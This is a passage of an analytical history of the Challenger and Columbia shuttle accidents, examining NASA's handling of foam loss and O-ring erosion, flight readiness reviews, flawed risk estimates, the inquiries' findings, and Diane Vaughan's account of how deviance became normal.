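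After STS-32R, engineers suspected that gas trapped under the foam had expanded and pushed it off, so they tried to fix the foam by making small holes to let the gas escape. The board's tests later pointed to other mechanisms. In the same year, NASA began to describe foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it required repair time between flights but did not threaten the vehicle. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that year that tile failures would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions. The new label made tile repairs look like a sufficient response, but it did not bring the tank into compliance, because the specification also prohibited debris that interfered with turnaround.

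STS-45 lifted off on March 24, 1992, while the foam anomaly from STS-42 was still open, which had not happened before. Marshall had told the flight readiness review that the foam loss was not a "safety-of-flight" concern. STS-45 came back with gouges in one of the carbon panels along the front of its right wing, the larger 1.9 by 1.6 inches. NASA's safety office was still raising concerns about them two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests found steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel, but nobody established where the metal came from. The gouges showed that debris could damage the type of panel that later failed on Columbia, but not that foam had caused this damage.

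Three months later, foam shed during STS-50 caused the largest area of tile damage NASA had yet seen. The Integration Office at Johnson, which handled problems involving more than one part of the shuttle, called the damage an "accepted flight risk". The tank project at Marshall called the foam loss "not considered a flight or safety issue". NASA let both descriptions stand, although only the first acknowledged a threat. Under the definition the board quotes, an accepted risk had to arise from circumstances unlikely to recur, but this was the third known foam loss from the same ramp, and most flights shed foam from somewhere.

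In 1993 NASA closed two more foam anomalies as "in-family". STS-87 later returned with so much damage that engineers called it "out-of-family" and investigated. They found that popcorn-sized pieces had started to come off earlier in the climb than usual because NASA had changed the gas used to expand some of the foam. Over nine missions, the tank project thinned the foam in the affected area and added vent holes. Foam came off on all nine while the anomaly remained open. After the tenth mission, the program decided that the shedding was down to an "acceptable level" and closed the anomaly. The board found that the changes had only returned the shedding to its usual level, which had never met the specification.

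### An "action" in place of an anomaly

On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, a corner of the left bipod ramp came off and hit the ring that attached the tank to a booster, gouging the ring's insulation three inches deep. The Intercenter Photo Working Group, which studied launch footage, recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly. NASA had classified every earlier bipod loss it had noticed that way.

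This time the Program Requirements Control Board, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, declined to classify the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have had to be dealt with before the next launch. Instead, it gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. An action only needed a due date, and the board chose December 5, although the next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. The due date later slipped until after the planned return of STS-107, Columbia's final mission, which flew after STS-113 despite its lower number. Classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly might have delayed STS-113 and put the space station schedule at risk.

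### The review of October 31, 2002

The foam loss still came up at the flight readiness review for STS-113. CBS News reported that it was the tank specialists' only "special topic". Jerry Smelser, the tank project manager, presented two slides. On the first, he stated that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue and that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp. The second listed eight reasons for flying.

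The first reason was that the foam work on the ramp had not changed since STS-54 in 1993, and the third was that the design, process and equipment had not changed for the last 60 tanks. Both statements were false, because NASA had changed the ramp's design with tank 76, fewer than 60 tanks before tank 115, which flew on STS-112. Even if they had been true, they would have offered little reassurance, because the next ramp would have been the same as the one that had just broken.

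Smelser's second reason was that foam had not caused "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights, though only 111 had flown by then. Most of those flights had not lost a piece of foam as large as the one on STS-112, so they were weak evidence of what such a piece might do. The reviewers knew of four flights that had lost ramp foam, and in each case it had hit something that could survive the impact. If each large piece had a one-in-five chance of destroying the orbiter, an orbiter would still survive four in a row about 41 percent of the time. Smelser also counted only damage from foam, which left out STS-27R.

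The slide listed three more reasons: everyone who built the ramps had over 20 years' experience, the work relied on craftsmanship and approved processes, and inspection and handling had not changed. It included tank 115, which flew on STS-112, as an example of their work, so their skill had not prevented the foam loss on that flight.

The seventh reason was that the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". As the board pointed out, Smelser could just as accurately have said that another loss was as likely as before. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". He compared STS-113 only with earlier flights, and so assumed that their risk had been acceptable.

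Another problem from STS-112 received far more attention at the same meeting. One of two redundant systems for firing the charges that released the shuttle from the launch pad had failed, and the other had worked. NASA's *STS-113 Flight Readiness Review* (2002), a presentation from the ground operations team, contains more than 30 slides on this failure, showing how engineers tested and ruled out one possible cause after another. The firing system had a backup, but NASA had recognized from the beginning that the heat shield had none, according to testimony reported by Spaceflight Now. But the firing failure was new, and reviews that concentrated on changes were likely to spend more time on it than on a familiar problem.

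Reviewers challenged Smelser. Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson, later wrote that they had "severely wire brushed" the tank project for claiming that foam had never been a safety issue. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned both the rationale and the old hazard report from STS-50, and asked for a new assessment of the hazard. The participants then agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and managers signed the certificate. The new label acknowledged a danger, but nobody changed the tank or updated the hazard report before the next two flights.

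### The 99 percent estimate

NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent probability that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The board says this estimate accompanied Smelser's slides, but the document it cites is dated November 7, a week after the review, and was written for the Mission Management Team's prelaunch meeting. Managers therefore had the figure before STS-113 flew on November 23, but some who signed on October 31 may not have seen it.

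The office based its estimate on the rate of loss over 61 flights. The board does not show the arithmetic, but one loss from 61 flights with two ramps each is one in 122, or 0.8 percent, which matches the estimate. There were three mistakes in this method:

- It counted the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, as though it were equally likely to do so.
- It began after STS-50, leaving out three known losses.
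- It treated flights without usable pictures of the ramp as flights without a loss.

Correcting these mistakes one at a time shows how much each contributed.

| Calculation | Count | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent basis of the estimate | 1 in 122 | 0.8% |
| Left ramp only | 1 in 61 | 1.6% |
| All losses known in October 2002, all flights | 4 in 111 | 3.6% |
| The same losses, flights with adequate pictures only | 4 in 71 | 5.6% |
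| Adding the two losses found in 2003 | 6 in 71 | 8.5% |

The left ramp shed foam on 6 of the 71 adequately photographed flights before Columbia's last flight, or a little over 8 percent. If that rate also applied to the next two flights, the chance of at least one foam loss was 1 − (65/71)², or about 16 percent. NASA found two of the six losses, on STS-52 and STS-62, only after the accident, when the board had it search its pictures again. From the four losses it already knew about, the safety office could have calculated a risk of about 6 percent for one flight and 11 percent for two.

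Six events are too few for a precise estimate. Assuming that the photographed flights were typical and that the risk stayed constant, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 17 percent, and even the low end is several times the safety office's figure. The count may also be too low, since a board briefing published by SpaceRef mentioned a possible further loss on STS-51F that is not on the final list. These percentages are the risk of losing foam, not of losing a shuttle. To estimate the risk to the shuttle, reviewers would have needed to know what a piece of that size could do to a wing, and nobody had tested it.

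STS-113 launched at night, and no camera recorded whether its ramp stayed intact.

### Why the STS-107 review did not discuss foam

The tank project's presentation for Columbia's last mission was three pages long, including the title page. In NASA's *STS-107/ET-93 Flight Readiness Review* (2003), dated January 9, Terry Greenwood reported "No Significant Changes" and no significant problems in preparing the tank, and certified it ready to fly once the remaining work was finished. The presentation covered the higher pressures the tank would have to withstand with newer engines, but not foam.

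Program rules required the review to cover in-flight anomalies. In October, Dittemore's board had declined to classify the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly, and NASA classified it as an action instead. Managers therefore did not have to discuss the loss in January or explain why the foam still had no fix. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought they should have discussed it anyway, because the action was still open and its deadline had slipped.

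### The strike on Columbia

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. The next morning, the photo group saw that a large piece of debris had hit the left wing 82 seconds into the flight. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so the group's chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to see whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit.

The contractor United Space Alliance initially classed the strike as out-of-family, and engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing formed a Debris Assessment Team. Over the weekend, a Boeing engineer estimated the damage with Crater, an equation that used the size, density and speed of debris to predict how deeply it would penetrate a tile. Tests had validated Crater for pieces up to three cubic inches. The piece from Columbia's tank was about 1,200 cubic inches, though the team thought it might be 1,920.

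Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. For the carbon panels, engineers used a similar method based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the debris hitting a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that foam would not break through because it is lighter than ice. They had no test of a large piece of foam to support either judgment, so they wanted pictures.

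On January 21, a United Space Alliance manager asked Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle integration at Johnson, how to obtain pictures of the wing. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the assessment team, e-mailed Shack a third request for images. Rocha wrote that without better images the team's answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He sent the request through Johnson's engineering directorate instead of the mission's chain of command, and shuttle managers later regarded it as something engineers would like to have rather than an operational need.

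That morning Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team and had attended the STS-113 review, asked her colleagues to find the October rationale for flying with foam loss, saying she hoped it had been good. After reading it, she wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She then told Smelser to address it at a meeting about preparing Atlantis for the following mission. She treated the weak rationale mainly as a problem for the next launch, while Columbia was in orbit with a damaged wing.

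On January 22, Hale and Austin's inquiries led the military to start looking for ways to photograph Columbia. When Ham learned of this, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They knew of none, and she did not ask the assessment team. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to one person's notes, Ham said that even if they saw something, they couldn't do anything about it. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

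The assessment team believed that managers had rejected its request for images. A United Space Alliance manager had said that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need", which the engineers could not show without knowing how bad the damage was. Rocha drafted a message calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. He later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

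About an hour after the cancellation, Ham asked whether foam was too light to cause any "safety of flight" damage. Austin replied that it was not, and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, wrote that a large enough piece could lead to the loss of the vehicle and crew. He nevertheless expected this strike to leave only a shallow gouge, because two or three earlier strikes by pieces of similar size had done so. These replies suggest that managers did not simply think foam was harmless.

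The assessment team reported on January 24. Boeing (2003) warned in its slides that the conditions were "significantly outside of test database", and cited the tile damage from STS-50 as evidence that harm was possible. An hour later, Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support, summarized the findings for Ham's team without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham asked whether they had seen pieces of this size before, and concluded the strike was a turnaround issue. The official minutes contain no mention of it.

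The board argues that the October rationale gave everyone a strong incentive to reach this conclusion, because anyone who called the strike a safety issue would have been contradicting the program's most rigorous review. The messages partly support this. Ham and Shack both looked up the rationale within days of the strike, and managers used its vocabulary throughout. But no record shows anyone citing it as a reason for canceling the request for pictures, and Ham thought it was poor. Schomburg's advice and the belief that nothing could be done for a damaged orbiter seem to have mattered at least as much. The board also concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

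No one had checked whether a damaged orbiter was beyond help. After the accident, the board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had found the hole early. The crew could have made their supplies last until February 15. Technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch on February 10 without skipping any necessary tests, and Columbia's crew could have crossed to it in spacesuits. NASA judged the plan challenging but feasible, provided that nothing went wrong and that managers knew about the damage before January 22, which was the seventh day of the flight and the day NASA canceled the request for pictures.

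## The view that managers failed to act on warnings

Engineers had objected to the booster joint years before Challenger was lost, and others asked for pictures of Columbia's wing while the crew was still in orbit. The most direct explanation for both accidents is that managers had warnings and made bad decisions. People who hold this view disagree about which decisions mattered in Challenger's case. The Rogers Commission stressed that the warnings never reached the senior officials who approved the launch. A House committee reviewed the same record and blamed years of poor engineering judgment by people who had most of the facts. Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, who took part in the debate the night before the launch, said Thiokol's engineers had given a clear warning and managers had overridden it.

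### The warning that stopped at Marshall

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch Challenger "flawed". It found that the officials who made it did not know about the recent O-ring damage, Thiokol's first recommendation to wait for 53°F, or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought they would almost certainly not have launched that day if they had known all the facts. William Rogers asked Moore, Aldrich, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, and launch director Gene Thomas whether they had heard of Thiokol's objections. All four said they had not, and Thomas said he would have held the launch if he had known.

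The best evidence for this version comes from Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood. After a preliminary call that afternoon, Lovingood believed Thiokol wanted a delay. He telephoned Reinartz at about 6:30 p.m. to say that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz did not alert him. When a commission member asked Reinartz whether he was the person who decided not to take the matter to Level II, he answered, "That is correct, sir."

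Rogers also asked Mulloy whom he had told about the O-ring problem. "Everyone, sir," Mulloy replied, adding that the flight readiness records would show it. The commission found no mention of the problem in the records for Challenger's last flight, and Mulloy had reported no anomalies in January 1986. He had a point about earlier flights, since Level I had heard about eroded rings several times in 1984 and 1985.

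The commission also found that managers had waived launch constraints at the expense of safety, that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that Thiokol had reversed its advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The testimony supports only part of the last finding. Lund said that hearing Hardy was appalled made him wonder what he had missed. Mason said the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him. Lund's answer suggests that Marshall influenced the decision, but neither man said he was trying to please a customer.

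The testimony of William Lucas, Marshall's director, gives reason to doubt that better communication would have stopped the launch. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimous in opposing the launch. But he said he had learned that morning that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F. Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch had reassured him. Aldrich and Moore might have accepted the same reassurance.

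### The House committee's disagreement

The House Committee on Science and Technology, which oversaw NASA and authorized its funds, published *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* in October 1986, four months after the commission's report. The committee heard 60 witnesses and could search all the evidence the commission had collected. It agreed that Marshall should have told senior officials about the engineers' concerns, but it thought the underlying problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top people at NASA and its contractors, rather than poor communication or inadequate procedures.

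The committee also defended the flight readiness reviews, which it considered exceptionally thorough. It thought no one could expect a review to stop a flight over a design flaw that managers had already judged an acceptable risk. It pointed out that managers at every level had heard about the erosion. This was true, but it made the reviews sound better than they were, because Moore and Aldrich knew about the erosion but not about the launch constraint.

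The committee has the better argument about whether the launch would have gone ahead anyway. It found no evidence that telling Aldrich and Moore about the O-ring concerns would have changed the outcome, and it compared those concerns with another problem from the same morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, would not give an unqualified go-ahead because of ice on the launch pad. Aldrich consulted NASA's orbiter manager and engineering directors, accepted their advice and proceeded. With the O-rings, he would have had a signed recommendation to launch from the contractor as well as Marshall's agreement. Aldrich's response to Rockwell's doubts is better evidence of what he would have done than anything officials said after the accident.

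The committee's main example of poor judgment was the briefing at headquarters on August 19, 1985. Michael Weeks, Moore's deputy for technical matters, chaired it, and the participants included propulsion managers from headquarters and six people from Thiokol. None of them proposed grounding the shuttle, and they chose to keep flying during a repair program that would take about two years. Weeks then told Moore that it was safe to continue. He first testified that he had also shown Moore the briefing papers, but withdrew that claim after Moore denied it.

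The participants disagreed about whether they had discussed temperature. Weeks said the papers contained no data on it. McDonald noted that Thiokol had listed the second ring's resiliency (how quickly the rubber springs back) among its highest concerns, but conceded that the connection with cold might have been lost. The briefing was therefore a weaker warning about cold than about the joint itself. *Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of the House report, dates the neglect of the joint to March 8, 1984, when NASA and Thiokol accepted some erosion. By then hot gas was getting past the putty, so the joint was not working as designed, and the committee argued that accepting erosion meant accepting "an allowable percentage of failure".

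### What Boisjoly and McDonald said

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that nobody in the room in Utah had said anything in favor of launching during the teleconference. Robert Ebeling, who had called the engineers together that afternoon, remembered them as adamant, because the forecast was far below any temperature for which they had data. Boisjoly said he left the room feeling "badly defeated", but he accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. He thought they had made a very tough decision under a lot of pressure. When a commissioner asked where the pressure came from, he pointed to NASA managers' comments on the call.

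McDonald's argument with Mulloy in Florida was more heated. McDonald understood that NASA had qualified the motor for temperatures between 40 and 90°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55. McDonald called this reasoning "asinine" because a booster held so much self-insulating propellant that hours of extreme cold would barely change the average, whatever the cold did to the seals. He also said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

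Mulloy and Reinartz therefore heard a plain warning from McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. But Hardy, listening in Alabama, had heard McDonald ask his colleagues, just before Thiokol left the line, to consider Hardy's point that the second ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching, and he testified that he knew nothing of McDonald's later arguments in Florida.

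McDonald also recalled Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy did not deny saying something like this. He explained that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. In a later interview with the documentary producer Retro Report, McDonald said that NASA had pressured Thiokol until the company "gave them what they wanted to hear". He called refusing to sign the recommendation the smartest thing he had ever done.

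The House Committee on Science and Technology found the engineers' efforts commendable but their advice inconsistent. NASA had called off several attempts to launch the previous mission, 61-C, for reasons unrelated to temperature. On some of those days it was colder than 53°F, and at the first attempt it was in the low 40s. McDonald knew of no one who had raised concerns about the O-rings then. He also confirmed that it had been colder than 53°F during earlier attempts to launch Challenger, and he could not say why nobody had objected. Boisjoly answered that nobody had expected such severe cold again before the joint could be fixed. His answer is reasonable, since the overnight forecast of 18°F was much lower than any temperature on those earlier days, but a 53°F limit would have ruled out some of the earlier attempts too.

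NASA raised the question of cold on January 27. According to the Rogers Commission's chronology, Lawrence Wear, Marshall's motor manager, asked a Thiokol manager at about 1 p.m. whether the company had any concerns about the forecast. The House committee doubted that Thiokol would have recommended a temperature limit if NASA had not asked. Marshall's managers asked about concerns and then argued against the recommendation they received, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that they did not want to know.

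### Pressure to fly

NASA had promised frequent, cheap flights. In 1976 it predicted 49 flights for fiscal year 1984 and 58 for 1985. By August 1983 it had cut those forecasts to 9 and 12, and it flew 4 and 8. It was still aiming for 24 a year when Challenger was lost.

The House Committee on Science and Technology explained why the number of flights mattered. The shuttle cost about $1.2 billion a year whether it flew or not, and each launch added about $60 million. That works out to $210 million per flight at eight flights a year, and $110 million at 24. Flying more often would have raised total spending but let NASA charge its customers less, as it had promised.

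The schedule affected safety. Some workers at Kennedy went weeks without a day off and worked consecutive 11- and 12-hour shifts, and fatigue contributed to an incident that threatened mission 61-C. Technicians took parts from one orbiter to equip another. The committee had "no doubt" that such pressures had created an atmosphere that allowed the accident to happen, and it accepted that Congress and the White House had helped to create those pressures.

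The committee also found a financial incentive at Thiokol. The company stood to earn a fee of about $75 million, mostly for keeping costs down. It faced penalties of $100,000 to $200,000 for each late delivery and $10 million if its motor caused a failure of the most serious kind, but no penalty for an eroded ring. As long as its managers believed that the joint would hold, they had little financial reason to stop deliveries and fix it. The committee suspected that this helped to explain why a short-term repair proposed by Arnold Thompson in 1985 had made no progress.

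This evidence shows that managers had a motive to keep flying, but it is much weaker evidence that the motive decided what they did about the O-rings. Mulloy's remark about April is the clearest link between the schedule and the argument over cold. But managers under pressure still delayed launches for dangers they recognized. NASA had repeatedly postponed 61-C, and it called off Challenger's launch on January 27 because of crosswinds. The schedule probably did more harm by making managers reluctant to treat a doubtful case as a danger.

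### The silent safety program

NASA also had safety staff whose job was to question such decisions. The Rogers Commission, which titled its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program", noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the Mission Management Team.

By 1986, NASA employed about 500 civil servants in safety, reliability and quality assurance, 71 percent fewer than in 1970. The agency attributed the fall partly to moving work to other offices. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality, whose staff checked the boosters, reported to the director who oversaw their development.

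NASA told the House Committee on Science and Technology that the agency's smaller staff had not missed any quality checks that might have contributed to the Challenger accident. The committee disagreed, saying that a quality representative at Thiokol had signed off on tests of how temperature affected the O-rings even though nobody had carried them out.

The commission's account of Marshall keeping its problems to itself is incomplete, because Level II had agreed to receive fewer problem reports. Until 1983, the projects had to tell Level II about all problems with flight-critical hardware. That year, the head of safety at Johnson proposed limiting the reports to parts that projects shared and parts where one project's hardware connected to another's, and Level II agreed. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall did not send its monthly problem lists to Aldrich's office or to Johnson's safety directorate.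 Marshall still had to report launch constraints, however, and failed to do so.

These cuts are a strong reason to hold senior managers responsible. They also make it harder to claim that managers at every level ignored warnings, because fewer people were left to warn them.

### The same pressures before Columbia

NASA created a headquarters safety office after Challenger but did not give it the direct authority the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. By 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, schedule pressure and the silent safety program had returned. The shuttle's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had handed some safety oversight to contractors.

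NASA now scheduled launches around the International Space Station. Only the shuttle could carry the station's remaining American, European and Japanese modules, and NASA had set a date for delivering one of them, a connecting section called Node 2. The board called this deadline an "artificial requirement" that had created intense pressure. The deadline is a plausible motive for the decision not to classify the foam loss on STS-112 as an in-flight anomaly, but, as with Challenger, a motive does not establish what the managers were thinking.

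The board was wary of explanations that ended with a manager who made the wrong decision. It argued that investigators who stop there tend to recommend fixing the part and replacing or retraining the person, and then everyone believes the problem is solved. NASA had done much of this after Challenger. It redesigned the joint, moved Mulloy and other managers out of the shuttle program, and appointed new directors at Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy, but different managers had come to accept foam loss from the external tank by the time Columbia was lost seventeen years later.

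### Five years of approvals

Bad decisions by a few people explain the events of the night of January 27 well. If Reinartz, Mulloy or Thiokol's four managers had acted differently, NASA might have postponed the launch.

The earlier approvals are harder to explain this way. NASA flew 22 missions between the first eroded O-ring in November 1981 and Challenger's last flight, and each needed signatures from the contractors up to headquarters. Managers had ignored warnings before the first launch, when Leon Ray and John Miller objected to the joint's design. But between 1981 and 1985, most of the engineers who knew the joint best did not ask for flights to stop.

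Boisjoly, the most important example, wanted an urgent repair but did not oppose flying in the meantime until the forecast took the joint outside the range he trusted. He warned Thiokol in July 1985 that the problem was serious, yet he later told the Rogers Commission that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions. Bench tests had shown that the second ring stayed in contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, long enough to seal if the first ring failed early. His main chart on the night before the launch was unchanged from the August briefing, where Thiokol had recommended that flights continue.

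Even astronauts, whose lives depended on the boosters, were not alarmed. John Young told the House Committee on Science and Technology that he and Robert Crippen had once heard at a Thiokol briefing that the seals were not even necessary. He doubted that astronauts would have stopped Challenger's launch if they had known about the O-rings. He asked whether an astronaut would refuse to fly if an engine specialist said tests had shown that a slightly cracked turbine blade was safe.

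Anyone who blames individual failings has to explain why so many people, in different jobs and with different interests, failed in the same way. Vaughan argues that they were following NASA's rules, while another sociologist, Charles Perrow, puts more weight on the power managers had over engineers.

### Did anyone knowingly gamble?

The most serious form of the accusation is that managers believed the joint might well fail and launched anyway to protect the schedule. Good evidence for this would be a private note in which a manager admitted a danger he denied at a review, or a witness who heard him admit it. Proof that someone removed a warning from a chart because it might stop a flight would also count.

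Managers withheld a good deal of information, but the record contains almost no evidence that they hid risks they believed were serious. They left the effect of cold and the launch constraint out of the Level I reviews. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA had "minimized" the joint's problems in briefings, but found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to think the risk was critical. It wrote that Moore had been "obviously misled" but not intentionally deceived. The House committee likewise found no evidence that middle managers had suppressed information they themselves thought significant.

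Much of this rests on testimony from people with reason to protect themselves. Their behavior at the time is not conclusive either. On the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy told Aldrich about the parachutes but not the O-rings. He might have thought the O-ring question was settled or preferred not to reopen it.

Linda Ham's message calling the October rationale for flying with foam loss "lousy" is the closest thing to a private admission in Columbia's case. It shows that she knew the rationale was weak, but not that she thought Columbia's wing had a hole in it.

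Managers can be at fault even if they did not knowingly gamble. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought that Reinartz might have broken NASA's policy on flight readiness by not reporting the teleconference. Mulloy accepted that more should have been done, and told the committee that NASA had recognized a design deficiency, failed to fix it, kept flying, and convinced itself "that it was an acceptable risk".

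## The view that following the rules made the danger normal

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied corporate crime, at first suspected that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled. In 1983 she had published a theory that organizations break the law because competition and scarcity push them to, their structure gives them opportunities, and regulators fail to deter them. In 1986 she wanted to test the theory on an organization not run for profit. Challenger looked like an obvious case of misconduct, and she expected it to fill one chapter. Instead, she spent ten years on it and wrote a 500-page book arguing that there had been no misconduct. The publisher of Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), an enlarged edition of the 1996 book, calls what happened "not skullduggery or misconduct but a disastrous mistake".

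### How Vaughan changed her mind

Vaughan (2004) lists her sources in *Theorizing disaster*, a later essay about her research. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews that government investigators had conducted for the Rogers Commission. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed never testified in public. Vaughan also obtained the engineering charts for every shuttle launch and interviewed many participants herself. She waited to interview the five most important NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask questions the commission had not. Her first interviews with them lasted four to eight hours each.

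Her view changed in the thirteenth month. She defined misconduct as breaking a rule, so she checked the three most controversial violations alleged by the commission against NASA's written procedures. She concluded that all three actions had complied with them. She dropped her hypothesis and began reconstructing the decisions about the booster joint in order from 1977 onward, comparing what people wrote at the time with what they said afterwards.

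Vaughan came to think that the commission had misread much of what it found. Richard Feynman was astonished to see "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. The commission had requested charts only for the boosters, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. In a 1981 safety document, NASA explained that some risk would always remain and that engineers had to decide before each launch whether it was acceptable. The phrase therefore showed that engineers had made this required decision, whether or not they had made it well.

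The commission's choice of witnesses also affected its understanding of the teleconference. According to Vaughan, 15 working engineers took part. The commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who favored it. She blames a three-month deadline and hindsight, saying that investigators who knew how the flight had ended looked for people who could explain the bad decision.

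Some of her other corrections are less convincing. She objects that Leon Ray's 1977 memo said it was unacceptable to leave the joint's design unchanged, but did not call the design itself unacceptable. That is accurate, but saying that a design must change is still a criticism of it. She also argues that when Roger Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe" in 1985, he was using an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. NASA did use the word that way, but Boisjoly's memo, which the Rogers Commission reprinted, also described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and the category did not require him to say that.

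### Five steps from a warning to a launch

Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol repeated the same five steps. The joint did something unexpected, which signaled danger. Someone officially acknowledged the signal, for example by filing a problem report. Engineers then reviewed the evidence, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. If it came back safely, the acceptance became a precedent for the next decision. The table shows this sequence for two flights about a year apart.

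| Step | After 41-B, February 1984 | After 51-C, January 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Eroded rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Blow-by in four joints, heat at a second ring |
| Acknowledgement | Thiokol filed a problem report | Mulloy asked for every earlier case |
| Review | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch | Thiokol found that cold had made blow-by more likely |
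| Acceptance | Level I accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" | Mulloy told Level I it was an acceptable risk and cited the 41-C review |
| Launch | 41-C returned safely | 51-D returned safely |

In early 1984 Thiokol still had to explain why any erosion was tolerable, because the design allowed for none. A year later Mulloy could point to an earlier approval. Reviewers were now asking whether the latest damage was much different from damage NASA had already accepted, rather than whether hot gas should reach the rings at all. By the end of 1985, they could also compare new damage with the far worse erosion on 51-B. The standard fell without anyone having to decide to lower it, because each group of reviewers started from the previous group's answer.

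### Why the warnings looked harmless

NASA's staff saw the O-ring damage one flight at a time, among anomalies on many other parts of an experimental vehicle, rather than in a single list as readers of an accident report do. Vaughan describes three ways this made the damage seem less serious.

Some signals were mixed because flights with no damage followed flights with damage. After 41-D came back with soot behind an O-ring, the next two flights had no erosion, so the problem could seem under control.

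Other signals were weak, meaning that people attributed them to circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Before 51-C, the shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which later reviewed the Challenger history, found that engineers knew in 1985 that they needed better data on cold and erosion. They did not consider the work urgent, partly because they did not expect Florida to be that cold again, but it was even colder a year later.

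Warning signs also became routine. O-rings came back eroded from seven of the nine flights before Challenger's final launch, and by then people could take erosion to mean that the joint was behaving as usual.

### The culture of production

This explains why a single flight did not alarm people, but not why they kept settling for small fixes while a permanent repair was still pending. Vaughan attributes that to the culture of production, a set of shared beliefs under which meeting the schedule and budget was part of doing the job properly. Engineers learn to expect limited money, respect the chain of command and look for good-enough solutions. NASA's engineers worked with these habits in an agency whose budget the White House and Congress had cut at the start of the shuttle program, and which had promised frequent flights to keep its funding.

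In 1992 the chief engineer of the booster project told Vaughan that nobody had been saying the vehicle was totally unsafe, and that a redesign needed a strong reason because it would take money and time. A manager on the same project remembered spending far more of each day on the parachutes than on the joints, because the boosters sank if the parachutes failed, and boosters were expensive. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," the manager said. This helps explain why Mulloy and Reinartz discussed the parachutes with Aldrich but not the O-rings the night before the launch.

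Vaughan's "culture of production" differs somewhat from the pressure to fly that both Challenger inquiries criticized. A manager under pressure may see a danger and be tempted to ignore it. In the culture of production, the schedule has already influenced what counts as a good enough reason to stop, so the manager may feel no temptation. Vaughan's main evidence is that managers and engineers agreed for so long. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had produced the analyses that supported earlier launches. They were also able to stop a flight, and Vaughan notes that they had previously caused a two-month delay.

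### Structural secrecy and the reviews

The flight readiness reviews should have interrupted this. Vaughan argues that they did not because of "structural secrecy", meaning that the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though everyone knew it existed. Engineers could argue all day at the lowest level, but the top review spent about ten minutes on the same subject, and by then the conflicting data had been left out.

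Reviewers at each higher level could question the booster project's reasoning, but they relied on the project for the analysis they were questioning, so further levels of review did not add a second analysis. Vaughan concludes that the reviews "ratified" the pattern of flying with erosion instead of reversing it. NASA's outside safety advisers were more independent, but they visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had called it serious.

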